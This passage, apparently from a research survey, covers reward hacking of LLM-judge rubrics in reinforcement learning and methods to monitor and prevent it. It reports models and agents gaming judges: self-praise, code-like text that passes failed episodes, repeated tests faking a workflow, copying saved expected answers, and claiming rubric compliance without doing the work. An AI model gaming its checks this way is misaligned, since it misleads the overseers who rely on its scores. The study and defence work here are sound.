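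In one run against a judge modelled on Milton, Anthropic's Fable 5 could request up to 1,000 scores. It tried several broad styles, looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, added them one at a time, and removed some to check that they mattered. The average score rose from 3.3 for a generic prompt to 6.2 on new topics. That closed 91% of the gap between instructions written without guidance and those written with access to the rubric.

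The agent's task was to learn the judge's preferences, so it wasn't cheating, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. But the result means that keeping the rubric secret is weak protection. GRPO can train an agent to satisfy a hidden rubric without any hypotheses about the judge, because it reinforces whatever happened to score well over thousands of episodes.

Models learn to exploit some weaknesses in a judge sooner than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following dataset, it began to exploit a bias toward certain words around step 116, toward a certain format around step 301, and toward self-praise around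 step 478. The model tended to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps.

Of these biases, self-praise took the longest to appear, so a short trial run could have missed it, yet it was also the most harmful. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

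### Do tool-using agents do this too?

The clearest published case is in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated environments that change while they work. Its developers used the benchmark's checker, which relies partly on an LLM judge, as a training reward. In search tasks that required only one change to the environment, the agent learned to fill the tool call for that change with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the judge to pass failed episodes. The developers don't report how often this happened, but they report that a general check on style stopped it.

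*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) bases part of its reward on a judge that checks whether the agent followed a sensible workflow, such as fixing a fault and testing again. The paper warns that an agent can imitate this workflow by running the same test several times without fixing anything. Criteria about method are especially vulnerable to this kind of imitation, which is another reason to write most criteria about results.

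A polished report can also mislead a judge before any training. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, had a seven-billion-parameter judge mark customer-service episodes whose outcomes were known from the database. The judge passed 17.3% of the failed episodes with a generic prompt and 11.5% with a rubric developed from episodes with known outcomes. The difference is three episodes, so it is only weak evidence that such rubrics help.

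Agents with file access can also look for the expected answers, which a model that only writes answers cannot do. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early test runs in which agents found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. No rubric would have caught this, because the answers were correct. The agents scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, compared with 68.1% in a clean sandbox. The sandbox also removed the agents' tools, so the copying may not explain the whole difference.

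ATLAS's agents scored lower on grounding after rubric training with Qwen3-30B. The drop resembles the loss of factual correctness in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, but nobody checked the judge's marks to see whether false credit caused the drop.

Agents are therefore likely to show both faults, but the percentages from written answers don't reliably predict how common the faults will be. An agent's judge has a much longer record to read and more opportunities to assume that a step took place. But a program can compare an agent's claims with the tool outputs, while a medical explanation has no log that could confirm it. None of these studies measured an exploitation rate for a tool-using agent.

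### A monitoring procedure

The training reward can't reveal either fault, so a trainer needs other measurements while the run is under way.

1. Set aside a few hundred tasks and never train on them. Save a copy of the agent every 20 to 25 steps and run it on these tasks.
2. Have the training judge and two or three stronger judges from other companies mark the same episodes against the same rubric. Calculate the stronger judges' average reward and the exploitation rate.
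3. Show the stronger judges pairs of episodes from the current agent and the starting agent, without the rubric and in both orders. Include the tool outputs, or the judges will reward invented details.
4. Plot the pass rate of each criterion or category separately, along with answer length, the number of claims and the number of repeated tool calls.
5. Read a sample of the episodes that gained most since the last checkpoint.

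If the training reward keeps rising while the reward from stronger judges stalls or falls, the training judge is giving false credit. If both rewards rise but the current agent starts to do worse in the comparison without a rubric, the rubric is probably missing something. The separate plots help to find what is missing. In the medical run, they would have shown disclaimers rising by 35 points while scores on the criteria against unwanted content fell.

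With 300 tasks and three judges, each check takes 900 grading calls if one call covers the whole rubric. These checks are affordable only because they are run occasionally. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

A general benchmark graded by a language model is not a good substitute for these steps. In the experiment with planted biases, the instruction-following model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly higher than the model trained without the bias, which scored 8.5. On IFBench, which tests the skill being trained, the self-praising model scored 23.7 and the other model scored 33.3.

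### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. It measures how close the model's ordinary answers have come to those it writes when it can see the rubric.

At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The model then calculated how probable each answer was with the rubric in view, and how probable it was with the prompt alone. For answer *j* to prompt *i*, let ℓ be the average log-probability per token. The self-internalization gap is the average difference over *n* prompts and *K* answers each:

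$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,j}\left(\ell_{i,j}^{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{i,j}^{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

If the answers average −0.9 per token without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. When the gap stops shrinking or widens again, the model has stopped learning from the rubric.

The method works because the answers written with the rubric in view are good both before and after training. In medicine, the panel scored them at 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards, about twice the highest score the model's ordinary answers reached.

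Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. In all four runs, the gap reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel reward's best point. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the seven-billion-parameter medical model peaked at step 250 by both measures, although the training reward was still rising at the end. Stopping where the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel reward for any of the three model sizes, while stopping at the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

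However, the gap can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because it measures progress towards answers written for that same rubric. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though judges without the rubric still preferred the original model. The gap can therefore replace the exploitation rate, and takes less work to measure, but it can't replace the rubric-free comparison.

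To use this method with agents, a trainer would have to run extra episodes with the rubric in view and count only the tokens the agent wrote. An agent told exactly what to report might also make it up when a tool fails. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the method only on written answers, so an agent trainer should first confirm that episodes with the rubric in view are better.

### Repairing the rubric before training

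Splitting bundled criteria addresses the most common of the three errors and takes little effort, but its separate effect is unknown because these studies didn't test it alone. It also can't make a weak judge as accurate as a strong one. Even if splitting had removed every error of this kind, GPT-4o-mini would still have given about 4.5 times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B gave with the original rubrics.

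*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric for gaps before training starts. One model writes a bad answer designed to pass every criterion. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms that it has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a change. In one example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia got full marks under the rubric.

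Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics written directly from the request ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. On one set of tests, the repair increased the average rubric only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. When a model described possible weaknesses without writing a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7%, so writing the bad answer seems to matter.

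Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with direct rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. The correction suggests that the gain didn't come from longer answers. But they didn't measure false credit during training, so the evidence that repairing rubrics prevents hacking is indirect.

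The method should suit agents if the attacker has to leave the real tool outputs unchanged. The attacker could take a real Steam episode and change only the agent's calls and final answer, for example by swapping two comment counts. If it could also rewrite the tool outputs, it would produce "bad" episodes that no judge could recognise as bad.

### Adding criteria for what to avoid

Rubrics that mostly reward content need stronger penalties for inventing it. In GPT-5's Steam rubric, the criterion that every claim must match the tool outputs is worth only 6 of 93 points. Raising its weight, or adding the gates and failure clauses described earlier, would reduce what an agent gains by inventing content.

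The best measured example is a length penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and its answers averaged 3,869 characters. With a length penalty, they averaged 1,815, and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. For agents, a penalty on total length might discourage necessary tool calls, so it seems safer to penalize only the length of the final answer.

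*Lean4AgenticRL* uses programs to detect repeated calls and commands that do nothing. Each step gets −1 if it breaks one of these rules and 0 otherwise. The agent can't collect points by following the rules, so the check gives it nothing new to exploit. *Lean4AgenticRL* reports that this largely prevents the most common tricks its developers saw, though they would have to keep adding rules as agents found others.

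### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric gives the model the same target at every step. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trained an agent to search for sources and write research reports, therefore revised its rubrics as the agent found new evidence and developed new habits. This method, RLER, did worse than a fixed rubric in the ARCO experiments, but new criteria helped in DRACO. The effect of revision apparently depends on the criteria it adds.

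Yang, Guo and colleagues try a simpler method, leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every training step. All episodes of a task lose the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing in the many steps that omit that criterion. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge gave the eight-billion-parameter model 30.1 in medicine and 57.4 in science, compared with 28.2 and 50.4 when it was trained on the full rubric. False credit in science also fell, from 37.3% to 29.5% of all criteria.

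Dropout slowed the decline, but in science the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with more than 21 without dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping training at that peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, although the two are easy to combine. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse than doing nothing, with a score of 27.0 in medicine. It probably increased the pressure on the model to satisfy the criteria it was learning to exploit.

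### Making the judge harder to fool

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge had the largest measured effect on exploitation. If a better judge is too expensive, a trainer can limit the assumptions allowed in grading.

In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model learned to claim that its answer satisfied the rubric even when the requested explanation was missing. After 600 training steps, in 41.2% of the groups of eight answers, every answer got full marks, so the rubric no longer distinguished between them. One way to counter this is to require evidence. The researchers regraded suspicious answers with a prompt that gave no credit for such claims and required a quotation for every content criterion. For agents, the quotation should come from the tool outputs or the final answer, and code can check that it appears there.

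Yu and colleagues hide the correct value from a judge model that has to extract a value from an answer, in case the judge copies the correct value instead. On answers that contained some working but no final answer, the judge wrongly gave credit to 11.5% with the correct value hidden and 15.7% with it visible. On answers designed to fool the judge, the rates were 18.0% and 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% either way, so a test without deliberately bad answers would have missed the difference.

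The complete method, which also includes program checks, gates and a specially trained judge, averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 image-question benchmarks, depending on the training data. Training on the final answer alone averaged 76.4 to 77.4, and the starting model averaged 73.5. These gains are modest and don't show how much each part contributed.

Agent trainers can't simply hide the tool outputs from the judge, because the judge needs them to check grounding. But if the Reddit output includes a comment count, the judge may credit an agent that never reported it. Trainers can solve this by having one model extract the counts from the agent's final answer alone, then using a program to compare them with the tool outputs.

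The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes two more defences for agents that operate graphical interfaces. ZeroGUI asks a judge about the screenshots several times and counts an episode as successful only if all the answers agree. This reduces only the false credit from chance errors. WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's current episodes, so the training data includes new tricks soon after the agent starts using them. This works only if something more reliable than the reward model labels those episodes.
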